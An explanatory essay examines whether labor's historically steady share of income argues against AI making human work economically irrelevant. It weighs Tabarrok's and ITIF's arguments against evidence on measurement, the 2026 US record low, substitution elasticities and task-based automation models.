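# Does the historical stability of labor's income share argue against AI making labor irrelevant?

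## What is the argument from labor's steady share?

The labor share is the fraction of an economy's income that people receive for their work, counting benefits and an estimate for the self-employed. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. On the usual account, the labor share stayed roughly steady through most of the industrial era, while machines took over one kind of work after another. Some writers infer from this that artificial intelligence will not make human labor economically irrelevant either.

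*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (Tabarrok 2025) makes the argument most plainly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task people now do. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes the blog Maximum Progress, argues that past automation is a problem for anyone who expects automation to strip workers of their income. Machines now do almost all the tasks that people did in 1800, yet by his figures workers still receive 50 to 60 percent of output, much as they did then. He attributes the apparent decline since the 1990s to mismeasurement, and the long-run stability to offsetting economic forces rather than luck.

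He allows that labor's share could change. He concludes only that a convincing story about AI automating most human tasks does not by itself show that the share will go to zero, because most human tasks were also automated over the last two centuries and the share did not go to zero.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, went further in its 2026 paper *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, a reply to people who want to shift taxes from wages to capital before AI erodes the tax base. From the 1950s to 2023, the US labor share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent, even as computers and the internet arrived. Displaced workers found other occupations, and ITIF sees "little reason to believe AI will be fundamentally different."

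ITIF also calculated how far labor's share would have to fall to reduce tax revenue. It starts from a share of 57 percent and revenue of about $4.7 trillion, which ordinary growth would raise to about $4.9 trillion the next year. The share would have to drop to roughly 52 percent in that year to cancel the gain. To keep revenue below its starting level for a decade, the share would have to keep falling to about 21 percent. ITIF considers that close to implausible, given an average decline of 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. The calculation shows only how large a fall would matter for taxes, and ITIF, like Tabarrok, relies on history for its belief that no such fall is coming.

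### A small example

A hypothetical town has a total income of $1,000,000 a year. Its fourteen employees earn $40,000 each, including benefits, for a total of $560,000. A self-employed baker earns $100,000 after expenses. The remaining $340,000 goes to the owners of the town's buildings and equipment.

Employees' pay alone is 56 percent of income. The baker is the awkward case, because part of her $100,000 pays for her hours and part is a return on her ovens. Krämer (2010), in *The alleged stability of the labour share of income*, describes the most common remedy, which is to assume that the self-employed earn the same average wage as employees:

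labor share = (employees' pay ÷ total income) × (all workers ÷ employees)

In this example, the labor share is 0.56 × 15/14, or 60 percent. The capital share is 40 percent, which includes $60,000 of the baker's income. If the statistician had counted $80,000 of her income as wages, the labor share would have been 64 percent, even though nothing in the town had changed.

Real statistics have the same weakness, and they also cover different amounts of the economy. The headline US measure leaves out farms and government and covers about three-quarters of gross domestic product (GDP), as Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share* explains. So one source may put labor's share at 57 percent and another at 60 percent for the same year.

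### From Keynes's miracle to Kaldor's facts

Economists of the early industrial age did not expect labor's share to be steady. David Ricardo thought the division of output among landlords, capitalists and laborers would be "essentially different" at different stages of society. Krämer reads Adam Smith as expecting wages to lag behind productivity, which would shrink labor's share over time.

The idea that labor's share is constant emerged with the wage statistics of the early twentieth century. Its most famous statement is in Keynes (1939), *Relative Movements of Real Wages and Output*, which reconsidered his earlier view that real wages fall when output rises. He thought that figures for manual labor's share of national income, among other evidence, should have made him more cautious. In Britain, the share was 40.7 percent in 1911 and between 40.8 and 43.7 percent in every year from 1924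 to 1935. In the United States, it stayed between 34.9 and 39.3 percent from 1919 to 1934, which includes the Great Depression.

Keynes called the stability of labor's share "a bit of a miracle." Firms' costs and the margin they add to those costs both change as output rises and falls. Labor's share holds steady only if the two changes cancel almost exactly, and Keynes saw no reason why they should. He admired the economist Michał Kalecki's explanation, but it amounted to saying that changes of one kind always happen to offset changes of another. Keynes believed the share was also stable over the long run, but his tables are weak evidence for that because they span less than a quarter of a century and count only manual workers, leaving out clerks, managers and professionals.

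In 1964, Paul Samuelson's textbook *Economics* named this regularity Bowley's law, after the British statistician Arthur Bowley. Krämer describes how rival schools of economics each found their own reason why the share must be constant. The law also had a political use, because if labor's share cannot change in the long run, union efforts to raise it are futile. Krämer thinks the data contradict the law. He adds that its defenders usually speak of "relative stability," which has no agreed threshold, so the share can vary by several points and still count as stable to someone inclined to see it that way.

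Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist, did most to make the steady share something that every theory of growth has to explain. Kaldor (1956) turned Ricardo's sentence around: at different stages of capitalist society the shares are "essentially similar." Five years later Kaldor (1961), in *Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth*, set out six regularities as a starting point for theory. Smith (2019), in *The Great Ratios in economics*, reproduces the list, which in brief runs:

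1. Output and output per worker grow at a steady trend rate, with no sign of slowing.
2. Capital per worker keeps rising.
3. The rate of profit on capital is steady, and well above the interest rate on safe long-term bonds.
4. The ratio of capital to output shows no long-run trend.
5. The profit share is higher where investment takes a larger share of output; where investment's share of output is constant, the shares of profits and wages are steady.
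6. Productivity grows at quite different rates in different societies.

The capital share equals the rate of profit multiplied by the ratio of capital to output. If owners earn 10 percent a year on capital worth three times annual output, they receive 30 percent of output and labor gets the other 70 percent. As long as the rate of profit and the ratio of capital to output both stay steady, as in the third and fourth facts, labor's share stays steady too. Kaldor also noted that real wages then rise in proportion to productivity, which is why people find the record reassuring.

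Kaldor called these facts "stylized" to warn that recorded statistics have too many problems to be summarized accurately. He wanted theorists to be free to concentrate on broad tendencies, ignore the detail, and build a theory that explained those tendencies without vouching for their historical accuracy. Robert Solow, whose growth model economists often use to account for Kaldor's list, said in 1970 that the facts were undoubtedly stylized, but that one could question whether they were facts. A stylized fact in Kaldor's sense is something to explain, and it is a weaker basis for a forecast than a measured law.

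Kaldor's fifth item also limits the claim of steady shares to societies or periods in which investment is a constant fraction of output. The first half of the item suggests that the profit share would be larger when that fraction rises. A boom in data centers could have this effect if it raised total investment relative to output. It may not, since Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, reports that spending on AI is crowding out investment in almost every other sector.

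### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Labor's share of income has stayed roughly steady through the industrial era.
2. Over the same period machines took over most of the tasks that people used to do.
3. AI is more automation of the same kind.
4. Therefore labor's share will stay roughly steady as AI spreads.

This is closer to ITIF's version than to Tabarrok's. Tabarrok needs only the weaker conclusion that extensive automation is not proof of a collapse, and the first two premises are almost enough to support that.

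Some critics use data to dispute premise 1. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) put the US labor share at a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, after decades between 60 and 65 percent. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) put the peak at 66.2 percent, in late 1960. If these figures are right, the share was steady only for part of the twentieth century. That would not mean labor is becoming irrelevant, since workers still receive more than half of income after a fall of about ten points over decades.

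Premise 2 is harder to deny, but it may prove less than it seems to, because the tasks of 1800 are an odd standard for judging today's economy. People who lost those tasks took up others, many of them new, and Tabarrok himself counts the creation of new tasks among the forces that protected labor's share. Machines may therefore do nearly all of the tasks of 1800 but a much smaller part of today's. If so, people's work has changed a great deal, with rather less net replacement of people.

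The most serious objection is to premise 3, because someone can accept the whole historical record and still raise it. Every earlier machine left some tasks that machines could not do, and workers shifted to earning their income from those. An AI able to do every task would leave none, and that has not happened in the past two centuries. Tabarrok answers with comparative advantage, the principle that even a worker who is worse at everything can gain by specializing and trading.

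Someone could also accept all three premises and still doubt the conclusion. A past regularity is a guide to the future only if its cause continues, and Keynes could not say what caused this one. Tabarrok (2025) grants in *What About The Horses?*, a follow-up to his own essay, that his case is "plausible and supported by history but it's not a mathematical deduction." He says it could fail if robots with human-like intelligence remained reasonably expensive and replaced many workers while adding little to technological progress or incomes, which he thinks is possible but unlikely.

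### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

Tabarrok's title is a claim about the value of labor, meaning wages, but his historical evidence concerns labor's share of income. Wages, labor's share, and employment can all move differently, so "AI will make labor irrelevant" may mean that labor's share approaches zero, that wages approach zero, or that there is no work.

Share and wage are linked by simple arithmetic, which Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, take as their starting point:

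average wage = labor share × output per worker

Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and labor's share is 60 percent, so the average wage is $60,000. If automation doubles output per worker to $200,000 while labor's share falls to 40 percent, the average wage rises to $80,000. Workers get a smaller share of output but earn a third more. The owners of capital gain even more, with their income per worker rising from $40,000 to $120,000.

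Autor and Kausik argue that something like this has already happened. They prove that, for any given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at a particular labor share, and they estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve industrialized countries they examined. They also estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. The result depends on assuming a competitive economy in which new technology or capital accumulation drives the share down. Autor and Kausik say that if firms are instead using market power to keep more for themselves, a falling share lowers wages directly. Their figures are also averages, which can rise while many people's pay falls.

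A steady share does not guarantee jobs. In the town with the baker, if five people came to earn $120,000 each while the other ten, two-thirds of the workforce, found no work, labor would still receive $600,000 out of $1,000,000, or 60 percent.

Economists who write about AI give different answers to the three questions. Krugman expects labor's share to fall faster and wages to grow more slowly, perhaps even to decline, but he does not expect mass unemployment. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and computing power grows without limit. Labor's share goes to zero in this model, but wages stay positive and on average exceed their level before AGI, and people may go on working. Their pay stops growing with the economy, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

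However, positive wages may not be enough to live on. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* objected that comparative advantage guarantees him work but not enough pay to eat. Others in the discussion pointed out that this could happen even if AI weren't free, as long as it was plentiful and cost less than keeping a person alive. Employers would then have no reason to pay a living wage for anything the AI could do, even if lower-paid jobs were always available.

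## Has labor's share really been steady?

Robert Solow doubted that labor's share was steady even before Kaldor drew up his list. Lebergott (1964), in *Factor Shares in the Long Term*, quotes Solow's suspicion that the steadiness "may be an optical illusion." In *A Skeptical Note on the Constancy of Relative Shares* (1958), Solow asked what standard economists were using when they called the share steady. The labor share of a whole economy is an average over its industries, and an average usually moves less than its parts because rises in some industries cancel falls in others. The economy-wide share is surprisingly steady only if it moves less than this canceling can explain.

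Close and Shulenburger (1971), in *Labor's Share by Sector and Industry, 1948-1965*, set out Solow's test. It uses the variance of each industry's labor share, which is the square of the distance that the share typically strays from its average. If the industries moved independently of each other, the total would have this variance:

variance of the total = sum over all industries of (industry's weight)² × (industry's variance)

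Suppose four industries are of equal size, and each has a labor share that typically strays 4 points from its average. The formula gives a variance of 4 × (1/4)² × 16 = 4, so the economy-wide share would typically stray 2 points. That much movement would need no special explanation. If some force held the economy-wide share in place, it would stray less.

Solow found no force holding labor's overall share steady in US data for 1929 to 1954. Young's *One of the things we know that ain't so* confirmed the result for the 35 industries that made up the entire US economy from 1958 to 1996. Labor's shares in these industries tended to move together, which made its overall share less steady. Garrido Ruiz, in *Are Factor Shares Constant?*, found the same in Spain.

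Labor's share also changed a great deal within individual industries during the years when its overall stability was becoming textbook knowledge. By Close and Shulenburger's figures, between 1948 and 1965 it rose from 62 to 75 percent in wholesale and retail trade and fell from 82 to 58 percent in communications.

This counts against Tabarrok's belief that offsetting forces, rather than luck, kept the share stable. Forces that worked from year to year should have shown up in these data. They could still work more slowly, and Young allows that the ratio may be meaningful as the result of offsetting changes over the long run, which a few decades of data can't confirm or rule out.

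### Two centuries of data

Economists had little long-run evidence when they adopted the steady share as a stylized fact. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, point out that Kaldor's 1961 paper gave no systematic evidence and described the world before 1950. Smith recounts that in the same year, Lawrence Klein and Richard Kosobud tested US data from 1900 to 1953 for trends. They found none in the wage share, but they did find trends in most of the other ratios they tested. Smith warns that the period may have been too short and that two world wars disturbed it.

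American figures for the nineteenth century are worse. Lebergott examined the series that went back to 1850 or 1900 and found that their makers had assumed so many constant ratios that "we can safely conclude nothing from them" about whether labor's share was constant. He also thought it useless to discuss labor's share in farming, construction or trade, where much of the income went to people running their own businesses. The claim that American workers received the same share in 1800 as today therefore rests on very weak numbers. Manufacturing has better records, and Lebergott's own estimates for it show almost no change between 1899 and 1953.

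For Britain, Smith charts a longer Bank of England series, spliced from two sources, in which labor's share stays between 55 and 75 percent from 1760 to 2016. He calls it "a matter of judgement" whether that is stable. Movements within that twenty-point range can greatly change how people live, and one did during industrialization. Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' Pause*, estimated that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent. This implies that labor's share fell by nearly a quarter, though the exact figure depends on differences between the price indexes for wages and output. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by another 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent, so labor's share recovered most of what it had lost.

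The British case supports both sides. Labor's share eventually recovered, and wages rose even while the share was falling. But the fall lasted sixty years, so most people who started work in 1780 died before the recovery was under way.

Thomas Piketty's estimates of capital's share in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) imply that labor received 60 to 65 percent of national income in both Britain and France in the late eighteenth century and through the nineteenth, 75 to 80 percent in the middle of the twentieth, and 70 to 75 percent by the early twenty-first. Kaldor was writing when labor's share was near the top of this range.

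Since the Second World War, labor's share has moved differently in different countries. Herrendorf and colleagues found no trend in labor's share in the US corporate sector until 1990, followed by a fall. In Britain, the share dropped in the 1970s and 1980s and then returned to its long-run average of about two-thirds. Krämer found that the average for the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, had been falling since the 1970s. France's share declined only mildly after a peak in the early 1980s, while Austria's fell strongly. In 2010, he described the United States as the country that came closest to a steady share.

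### Two explanations for the decline

Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman's *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014) did the most to persuade economists that the decline was widespread. Labor's share fell in 42 of the 59 countries they studied, each of which had at least fifteen years of data between 1975 and 2012. In the global corporate sector, it fell from roughly 64 to 59 percent.

Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the fall in labor's share to cheaper investment goods, especially computers. Their evidence is that labor's share tended to fall more in countries where investment goods became cheaper faster. Whether cheaper machines have this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labor that firms use when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. They estimate σ at about 1.25. If capital becomes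 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, firms use about 1.25 percent more capital per worker, so their spending on capital rises by about a quarter of a percent relative to their spending on labor. If σ were one, the increase in capital would offset its lower price and the shares would not change. Many other studies put σ below one, in which case cheaper machines would have raised labor's share.

David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen (2020) offer a different explanation in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. Some very productive firms pay a small share of their income to workers because they earn high profits or spread their fixed costs over enormous sales. When customers move to these firms, labor's share of total income falls, even if no firm changes how it divides its own income.

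Suppose ordinary firms pay 70 percent of their income to workers and superstar firms pay 40 percent. If ordinary firms produce 80 percent of output, labor's share is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40, or 64 percent. If they come to produce only 60 percent of output, labor's share falls to 58 percent.

Autor and colleagues tested this with US census records from 1982 to 2012 covering manufacturing, retail, wholesale, services, finance, and utilities and transportation. Sales became more concentrated in all six sectors. In the average manufacturing industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from 38 to 43 percent. Labor's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. Most of the fall came from business moving to firms with lower labor shares, while the typical firm's labor share changed little.

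On this account, labor's share can fall without machines replacing people. Technology could still play a role, since software and online selling may be what allows one firm to serve a whole market. Economists have also blamed weaker unions, competition from low-wage countries, and changes in the age of the workforce. These causes are hard to separate because many of them happened at the same time.

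### How much of the fall is real?

The headline US series for labor's share, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), counts employers' contributions to benefit plans as compensation, along with wages and salaries. Moving pay from wages into benefits therefore leaves total compensation unchanged. Tabarrok thinks the decline in labor's share is only apparent, because employers have moved pay into benefits such as health insurance. That could explain a fall in a series that counted wages alone, but it can't explain the fall in the headline series.

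One better reason to doubt the size of the decline is the way self-employment is measured. The Bureau uses a common method, which assumes that the self-employed earn the same pay for their work as employees. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attribute about a third of the fall in the headline series to this method. In other rich countries, Krämer found that labor's share fell more steeply when the self-employed were included than when only employees were counted. When a shopkeeper closes the shop and takes a job, the employees' share rises even though workers as a whole have gained nothing. Karabarbounis and Neiman, like Herrendorf and colleagues, avoid most of the problem by looking only at corporations.

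Labor's measured share also depends on how software and research are counted. US statisticians used to treat both as running costs, but they began to count software as investment in 1999 and research in 2013, and revised the older figures to match. Suppose a company has an income of $100 million and pays its workers $65 million, including $5 million to researchers. Under the old rules, labor's share is 65 percent. Under the new rules, the company has also produced $5 million worth of research for its own use, so its output is $105 million and labor's share is 62 percent, although nobody's pay has changed. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020) argue in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* that this accounting change explains the entire long-run decline in labor's share in the United States.

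The decline that comes from counting software as capital is partly a matter of accounting, but it may also be what the early stages of a shift toward AI would look like. Businesses spend more on software and research than they once did, and the assets they create belong to the owners. If AI models take over people's work, they will also count in the national accounts as intangible assets whose income goes to capital.

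Labor's share also depends on whether depreciation is subtracted from income. Part of what capital receives only replaces machines and software that have worn out or become obsolete, so nobody can spend it on anything else. If workers receive 60 out of 100 and depreciation takes 15, labor's share of what is left is 60 ÷ 85, or 71 percent. If workers later receive 58 and depreciation takes 20, their share has fallen by two points before depreciation but risen to 72.5 percent after it. Matthew Rognlie made this correction for the G7 economies in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015). He found that capital's share after depreciation had increased since 1948, but that the whole increase came from housing. In the rest of the economy, it fell until the 1970s and then rose by about as much.

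Housing can't explain much of the fall in the headline US series, though, because the Bureau leaves out owner-occupied homes. Depreciation and software could explain a good part of it. Those two corrections overlap because software depreciates quickly, so adding them together would overstate how much of the decline they remove.

### The record low of 2026

The headline US labor share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and was still 63.9 percent in the first quarter of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Most of the fall came soon after. Phillips shows the share mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010.

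Labor's share was clearly low in 2026, and the differences of a tenth or two of a percentage point between estimates mean little. In August, GDN Online reported a first estimate of 52.9 percent for the second quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered it to 52.8 percent in September, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The annual revision of the national accounts then changed the figures from 2021 onward. In November, the Bureau put the third quarter at 53.0 percent and called that the lowest in the series, so the revised second-quarter figure can't be below 53.0 percent. The third-quarter figure is also preliminary, with a revision due on December 8.

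A broader measure has also reached a low. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits are on course to be less than half of gross domestic income this year, which has not happened in any other year since 1929. This measure covers the whole economy, including government, and leaves out the self-employed, which helps explain why it is lower.

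AI can't have caused most of this decline. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the headline share had already been in the mid-50s for more than a decade. At least nine of the thirteen points lost since 1960 were gone before companies had any generative AI to use. Even the latest drop may have other causes. For *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon. Daco credits the recent productivity gains mainly to older kinds of automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. He expects AI to concentrate income further, and he doesn't regard 50 percent as a floor.

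Labor's share is low, but pay and work have not collapsed. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.1 percent, pay per hour by 1.0 percent after inflation, and total hours worked by 0.2 percent, so workers were getting a smaller fraction of a growing total.

Autor and Kausik examined eleven other countries that had the same computers, including Japan, Germany, France and Britain, and found that labor's share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021, by 0.06 percent a year. This is evidence against the view that digital technology lowers labor's share wherever it is used. It doesn't contradict Karabarbounis and Neiman, whose data begin twenty years earlier and so include Europe's declines of the 1980s.

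### What a thirteen-point fall proves

If "steady" means that the share keeps returning to a fixed level, the first premise of the argument is false for the United States and doubtful elsewhere. The premise holds in a looser sense, because labor's share in the countries with the best records has mostly stayed between half and four-fifths of income over two centuries of enormous technical change. That is enough to support Tabarrok's modest conclusion. It is not enough for ITIF, which expects future declines to be as slow as the past average, even though the headline series has fallen much faster since 2000 than it did before.

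Even at the faster pace, labor would take a long time to become irrelevant. The headline share has fallen about eleven points since 2000, and at that rate it would take nearly 130 years to reach zero. This only illustrates the scale of the change, since the pace may not stay the same. And if the main cause is the growth of superstar firms or the weakness of unions, the record low isn't evidence about how machines affect labor's share.

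The fall in labor's share has not necessarily made workers poorer. Autor and Kausik estimate that it contributed about 16 percent of US wage growth. In their model, a 1 percent fall in labor's share directly lowers wages by 1 percent, but it accompanies technology that raises output by more, so wages rise by about 2.4 percent on net. In the other eleven countries, they estimate that the rising share held wage growth back by about 6 percent. The size of these effects depends on the logarithm of capital per hour of work, and therefore on the units used to measure capital, so the 16 percent is at best a rough figure. Their exception for market power also matters here, because the studies they list for it include Autor's own paper on superstar firms.

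## Why did the share hold while machines took over so many tasks?

Automation is the most likely reason that labor's share did not rise. Most estimates put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, below one, which means that the share should have risen a great deal as workers got more and better machines. The simplest explanation for its stability, that the share cannot change, assumes that σ equals one. The textbook version of Solow's growth model makes this assumption by using the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which fixed exponents determine what capital and labor each receive, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues explain in *AI and jobs* (2025). No invention or investment can change the split in that model.

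### What more capital does to the shares

Suppose σ is constant, and capital and labor each earn what one more unit of them would add to output. The shares then follow a rule:

capital's income ÷ labor's income is proportional to (effective capital ÷ effective labor)^((σ−1)/σ)

"Effective" means that quality counts as quantity, so a machine that becomes twice as productive counts as two machines.

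In a hypothetical economy, capital receives $1 for every $2 that labor receives, and effective capital per effective worker then rises tenfold while the workforce stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio of capital's income to labor's falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and capital's share from 33 to 5 percent. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, to 1.58, and capital's share rises to 61 percent.

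| σ | Capital share afterwards | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4 times as high | 2.0 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 2 | 61% | 3.0 times as high | 1.7 times as high |

Wages rise whatever σ is, even where labor's share falls.

When σ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in capital leaves its owners with about a fifth of their former income. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, compare them to people who own all the oases in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, the price of water falls by a larger factor than the quantity rises.

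### How easily do machines replace people?

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates of σ from 77 studies. They put the long-run figure for the whole US economy between 0.45 and 0.87 and rejected the Cobb–Douglas value of one.

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, think the true figure is lower still. The 3,186 estimates they collected average 0.9, but researchers are more likely to publish statistically significant results, and an estimate from noisy data is significant only if it is large. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Also giving more weight to the methods they consider best lowered it to 0.3, though they admit that the choice of methods is subjective.

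Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated σ from census records of individual US factories. They compared factories in places where wages differ for reasons unrelated to technology, such as a climate that attracts workers. Within a factory, σ was roughly 0.3 to 0.5. But when wages rise, factories that rely on machines also win customers from those that rely on people. Including this shift raises the estimate to 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole.

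These results conflict with the σ of 1.25 that Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated by comparing countries. Gechert and colleagues found that this method tends to produce high estimates. Part of the disagreement may also come from what each estimate holds fixed. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) points out that if firms respond to cheaper capital by automating more tasks, capital replaces labor more easily than σ for a fixed set of tasks would imply. The case for a σ below one is therefore strongest when the division of tasks between people and machines stays the same.

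We can also check this with data on computers, without estimating σ. Jones and Tonetti show that the share of US business income going to computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. The price of computing fell faster than businesses found uses for it. These figures predate most of the recent spending on AI data centers.

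### Better machines against further automation

In *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu (2024) explain how automation can continue without changing labor's and capital's shares of income. When machines get better at tasks they already do, those tasks become cheaper and a larger part of spending goes to the tasks that people do, which lowers capital's share. When machines take over another task, the income from it moves from workers to the owners of machines, which raises capital's share. The shares stay constant if the two effects cancel.

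Suppose making a product requires ten tasks, each of which must be done in full. Machines do five tasks at a cost of $5 each, and people do the other five at $10 each. Capital receives $25 and labor $50, so capital's share is a third. The machines then become four times as productive, which cuts the cost of their tasks to $1.25 each. Capital now receives $6.25 and labor still receives $50, so capital's share falls to 11 percent. Machines then take over three more tasks, also at $1.25 each. They now do eight tasks for $10 and people do two for $20, which brings capital's share back to a third.

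Labor's share is unchanged, although machines now do four-fifths of the tasks instead of half. The product costs $30 instead of $75, so a worker's $10 buys two and a half times as much of it. Jobs are less secure, because each product needs two human tasks instead of five. Everyone stays employed only if customers buy two and a half times as many products or the displaced workers find other work.

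Jones and Tonetti looked for this pattern in the US private business sector:

| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital share | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |

Over half a century, the proportion of automated tasks more than doubled while capital's share barely moved. The share rule accounts for this. Jones and Tonetti's growth figures imply that capital per unit of labor rose by about 3 percent a year. Automation spread that capital over so many more tasks that its effectiveness fell by 1.0 percent a year, even though machines improved. It also concentrated people on fewer tasks, which helped raise labor's effectiveness by 2.3 percent a year. As a result, effective capital per effective worker hardly changed.

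They also calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. By 2023, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero, leaving nearly all income to labor. But total income would have been much smaller, with at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the combined amount of capital and labor) lost.

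The weak point in this explanation is the estimate of how many tasks were automated, because the results are very sensitive to it. Jones and Tonetti asked the AI research tool ChatGPT Deep Research to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. They call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. With the AI's figures, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If automation was half as fast as the AI reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The data would then no longer show that better machines had put much downward pressure on capital's share, and there would be little for automation to offset.

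The count doesn't explain the jump in capital's share after 2000 either, because by the same figures automation slowed slightly. Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition, so they count any extra profit from market power as capital income. The growth of superstar firms could therefore account for some of the jump.

Oberfield and Raval found opposing forces in manufacturing without relying on an AI's judgment. From 1970 to 2010, wages rose relative to the cost of capital. With σ below one, this alone would have raised labor's share by about a tenth of a percentage point a year. All other forces together lowered it by 20 points, about half of that after 2000. These included offshoring and market power, so not all of that 20-point drop can be attributed to automation. The opposing forces did not balance, and labor's share in manufacturing fell from about 73 percent in 1970 to 55 percent in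 2011.

### Demand, new tasks and invention

Tabarrok's defense of labor relies on several forces that take effect when machines replace people, and some of them protect wages or jobs but not labor's share.

Higher demand is the most familiar explanation. Mechanized farming made food cheaper, so families had more money for textiles and cars, and those industries hired people. The printing press made books so cheap that, by Tabarrok's account, the number of authors grew enormously. But higher demand mainly increases output, and it raises labor's share only if the extra spending goes to industries that pay an unusually large part of their income to workers.

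More capital per worker also raises wages, and when σ is below one it raises labor's share too. Replacing an old machine with a better one, as when a tractor replaces a horse-drawn plow, has the same effects because no worker loses a task to the new machine.

New tasks raise labor's share directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, consider them the reason the share stayed stable. In their model, automation always lowers labor's share of an industry's income, whatever σ is, and new tasks at which people have the advantage always raise it. In the simplest case, σ is one and labor's share equals the fraction of tasks that people do. If people do 60 of 100 tasks and machines take over 10 of them, labor's share falls from 60 to 50 percent. If 10 new tasks for people then replace 10 old tasks that machines did, the share returns to 60 percent.

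In the nineteenth century, new jobs appeared for machinists, engineers, conductors and managers, and factories and offices hired people while farms mechanized. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

The balance between displacement and new tasks didn't last. Between 1947 and 1987, automation displaced 17 percent of jobs in the industries that adopted it, according to a World Economic Forum article (2020). New tasks made up for the displacement in that period, according to Gunn's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary of Acemoglu and Restrepo's research. From 1987 to 2017, displacement was larger and new tasks contributed much less. Growth in total pay per person fell from 2.5 to 1.33 percent a year, which Gunn attributes partly to slower productivity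 growth. If automation reliably created enough new tasks to replace the old ones, the faster displacement after 1987 should have brought more of them.

Acemoglu and Restrepo infer new tasks from changes in each industry's labor share that wages and the cost of capital can't explain, rather than counting the tasks directly. The effect of a stronger union could therefore be counted as new tasks, and the effect of a weaker one as automation. So the finding that new tasks balanced automation before 1987 partly restates the fact that labor's share was steady. It is more than a restatement, because they also check their estimates against separate measures of automation and of new tasks.

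Jones and Tonetti explain the same steadiness without new tasks. They asked the AI only for tasks that existed throughout the period, and they treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks. In their account, better machines kept the share steady. If they are right, labor's share is in danger when automation spreads faster than the machines already in use improve, rather than when people run out of new things to do, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's account implies.

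Tabarrok's remaining force is the direction of invention. When labor is expensive, inventors have more to gain from saving it, and their inventions push labor's share back down. When automation leaves many people available at low wages, it becomes more profitable to find uses for them. Oberfield and Raval worked out that if σ is below one for a given state of technology, allowing inventors to respond brings it closer to one but never above it. This response would therefore have helped to steady labor's share, but could not have fully reversed a change in it.

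### Was labor the bottleneck?

Trammell and Patel think the steady share shows how badly the economy needed workers. Neither capital nor labor was much use without the other, so spending on the two rose together, as it does for left and right shoes. If capital had been a good substitute for labor, its share would have grown as it accumulated, and centuries of rough stability would have required a coincidence.

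They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labor. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that can do the same work, making the robots 1 percent more efficient is worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent more efficient. So if inventors concentrate on saving labor, the economy is probably short of people. If machines could have replaced people generally, they could also have built more machines without waiting for workers, and each technical advance could have permanently raised the growth rate. Instead, growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady.

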